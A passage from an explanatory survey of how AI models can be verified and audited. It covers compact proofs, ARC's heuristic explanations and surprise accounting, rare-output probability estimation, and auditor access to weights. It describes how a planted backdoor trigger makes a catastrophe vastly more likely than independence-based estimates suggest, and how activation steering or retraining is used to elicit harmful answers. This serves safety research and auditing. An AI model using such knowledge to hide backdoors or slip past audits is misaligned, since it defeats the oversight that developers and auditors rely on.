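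The guarantees weaken because of approximation errors that nobody can explain. Suppose an approximation leaves 100 errors of 0.01, each as likely to be positive as negative. Their sum is typically about 0.1, but a proof must allow for a total of 1 unless it shows that some of them cancel. In the transformers, one important matrix is the product of four others. Approximating each of the four causes little error in practice, but the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel.

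A better explanation of the same network can make the guarantee much stronger. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies compact proofs to networks that learn a kind of abstract multiplication. In one example, a proof based on one explanation guaranteed 100% accuracy and a proof based on another guaranteed 0%. The method gave useful guarantees for most of the trained networks.

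These proofs still required people to study each kind of network by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate the work with a crosscoder, a program that learns to describe the activations in all layers as combinations of a few features. The proof bounds the crosscoder's error one layer at a time:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error in that layer

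If each layer's Lipschitz constant K is 2, an early error can grow a thousandfold over ten layers. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the bound was informative for a single layer of a certain type but vacuous for the whole model. The largest new errors come from features that interact. Training the crosscoder to avoid these interactions helped, but not enough to give a useful bound on the whole model. It raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 80% and increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by 20%.

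### Assuming that errors cancel

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, has concluded that proofs won't scale to large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes heuristic explanations as something between proof and sampling. A heuristic explanation is an estimate that assumes unexplained parts of a network behave like random noise until somebody points out a pattern in them. People already reason this way about the digits of π. They expect a tenth of the digits to be zeros, even though this hasn't been proved, because nobody has found a reason for any other share.

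In the example of 100 small errors, a heuristic explanation would use 0.1 instead of 1. For the transformers that pick the largest number, ARC obtained estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proven limits. But such an estimate can be wrong, and a newly discovered pattern may overturn it. It has neither the certainty of a proof nor the stated confidence of a random sample.

One therefore needs a way to judge whether an explanation has captured enough. ARC's answer is surprise accounting, which adds up two quantities in bits, where one bit is the surprise of guessing a coin toss correctly:

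total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, yet it outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each of the 256 results is a coin toss that happened to come up "true". Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which costs one bit, makes this less surprising because an OR gate outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. Adding further patterns gives the following totals:

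| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.2 | 107.2 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is complete. The bottom half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the top half, and "something or its opposite" is always true. This explanation is also a proof, though a good explanation need not be one. The third row hardly lowers the total, but the final step would not work without its pattern. A search that kept only immediate improvements might stop there. The totals also depend on which alternatives are considered. The OR gate counts as one bit only because ARC treats AND as the only alternative.

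Trained networks are much harder to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC discusses three of them and fully understands the smallest but not the largest.

### Rare outputs at equal cost

A more practical test is whether an estimate made with the internals is more accurate than random sampling for the same amount of computing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple case in which it would be. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the three probabilities takes about three million samples, and multiplying the probabilities gives 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

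The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If a hidden trigger makes all three true once in ten million inputs, the true probability is 100 billion times higher than the estimate, while the probability of each condition on its own looks much the same. Somebody who plants a backdoor would create this kind of dependence.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is the first systematic comparison of methods for this task. Wu and Hilton used each method to estimate how often a given token would be a trained transformer's top choice, testing models with one, two and four layers on random inputs from eight distributions. The true probabilities, which they measured with over four billion runs, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually have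 given an estimate of zero.

Wu and Hilton's best methods used importance sampling. The verifier draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is more common, and gives each result a lower weight to compensate. On the spike network, a verifier who suspects the region from 0.7 to 0.701 can sample only there. Half of those inputs violate the limit, and each counts for a thousandth because the region is a thousandth of the range, which gives the correct estimate of 0.0005. Wu and Hilton used gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output, to find regions likely to produce the rare output. Other methods fit a distribution to the activations or scores and extrapolate to rare values. They did worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling.

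Importance sampling still has to find an input that produces the rare output, and if it finds none, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton corrected each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a verifier wouldn't know in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the methods on the same models without this correction, and the input searches often gave estimates of zero. Their own method applies multi-level splitting, the staged search described in the third section, to the activations just before the output. It was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models when underestimates and overestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted for more, an older extrapolation method did better because it tends to overestimate. A safety auditor might reasonably prefer that method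 for this reason. Neither method offers a guarantee, because both rely on assumptions about how the activations are distributed.

The clearest improvement over sampling so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies feed-forward networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Its method starts from the mean and spread of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate how these change in each layer, without running the network. It also calculates the largest departures from a normal distribution in each layer.

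For networks 256 units wide, the best versions of the program were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, measured in arithmetic operations, when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight layers, the most detailed version was less efficient than sampling. The advantage was greatest for rare outputs. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the program estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error below 30%. With that many samples, sampling would nearly always estimate these probabilities as zero.

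ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that its program often takes longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has optimised it for real hardware. A more serious limitation is that training creates the patterns the method ignores. ARC suspects that handling them will require extra information, built up alongside the network during training. If so, access to every weight would not be enough for a verifier, which would also need a record of how the developer arrived at those weights.

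For full-sized language models, access to the internals currently helps mainly by making bad answers easier to produce. Researchers can push a model's activations in a harmful direction, collect the harmful answers, and weight each by how likely the unmodified model was to give it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) reports that earlier work of this kind needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for harmful answers with a probability of around one in 10,000. The paper's method retrains the weights instead, so it needs no initial examples of the harmful answer.

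### What auditors should be able to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send queries may miss faults that an auditor with the weights would find. The weights let an auditor use gradients to search for harmful inputs, examine activations, and fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that normally stay hidden. The paper also argues that auditors should see material outside the model, such as documentation and training data.

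Access to gradients and activations makes rare failures much easier to find, but it helps much less in proving that there are no faults. The exact verifiers in the second section can't handle large language models, and compact proofs already become vacuous at 33 million parameters. An auditor who has a frontier model's weights and finds no faults has better evidence than one who only sent prompts, because the search was stronger, but it still doesn't prove that the model has none.

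Developers reply that weights are valuable and that nobody can undo a leak. This is a good argument against handing out copies, but a weaker one against other forms of access. Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines, runs the auditor's programs there and returns only agreed results. Gradient searches, activation readings and fine-tuning can all work this way. This has two drawbacks: the developer may learn what the auditor is looking for, and the auditor needs some assurance that the machine holds the same weights that customers use. The identity checks in the sixth section can provide part of that assurance.

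*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most outside evaluators have had far less access than this, typically only to prompts and outputs. The recent cuts in access to log-probabilities matter because an evaluator has to know how likely the original model was to give a harmful answer in order to weight that answer correctly. Text alone doesn't show this for an answer that practically never appears, so an evaluator with only text has to fall back on plain sampling.
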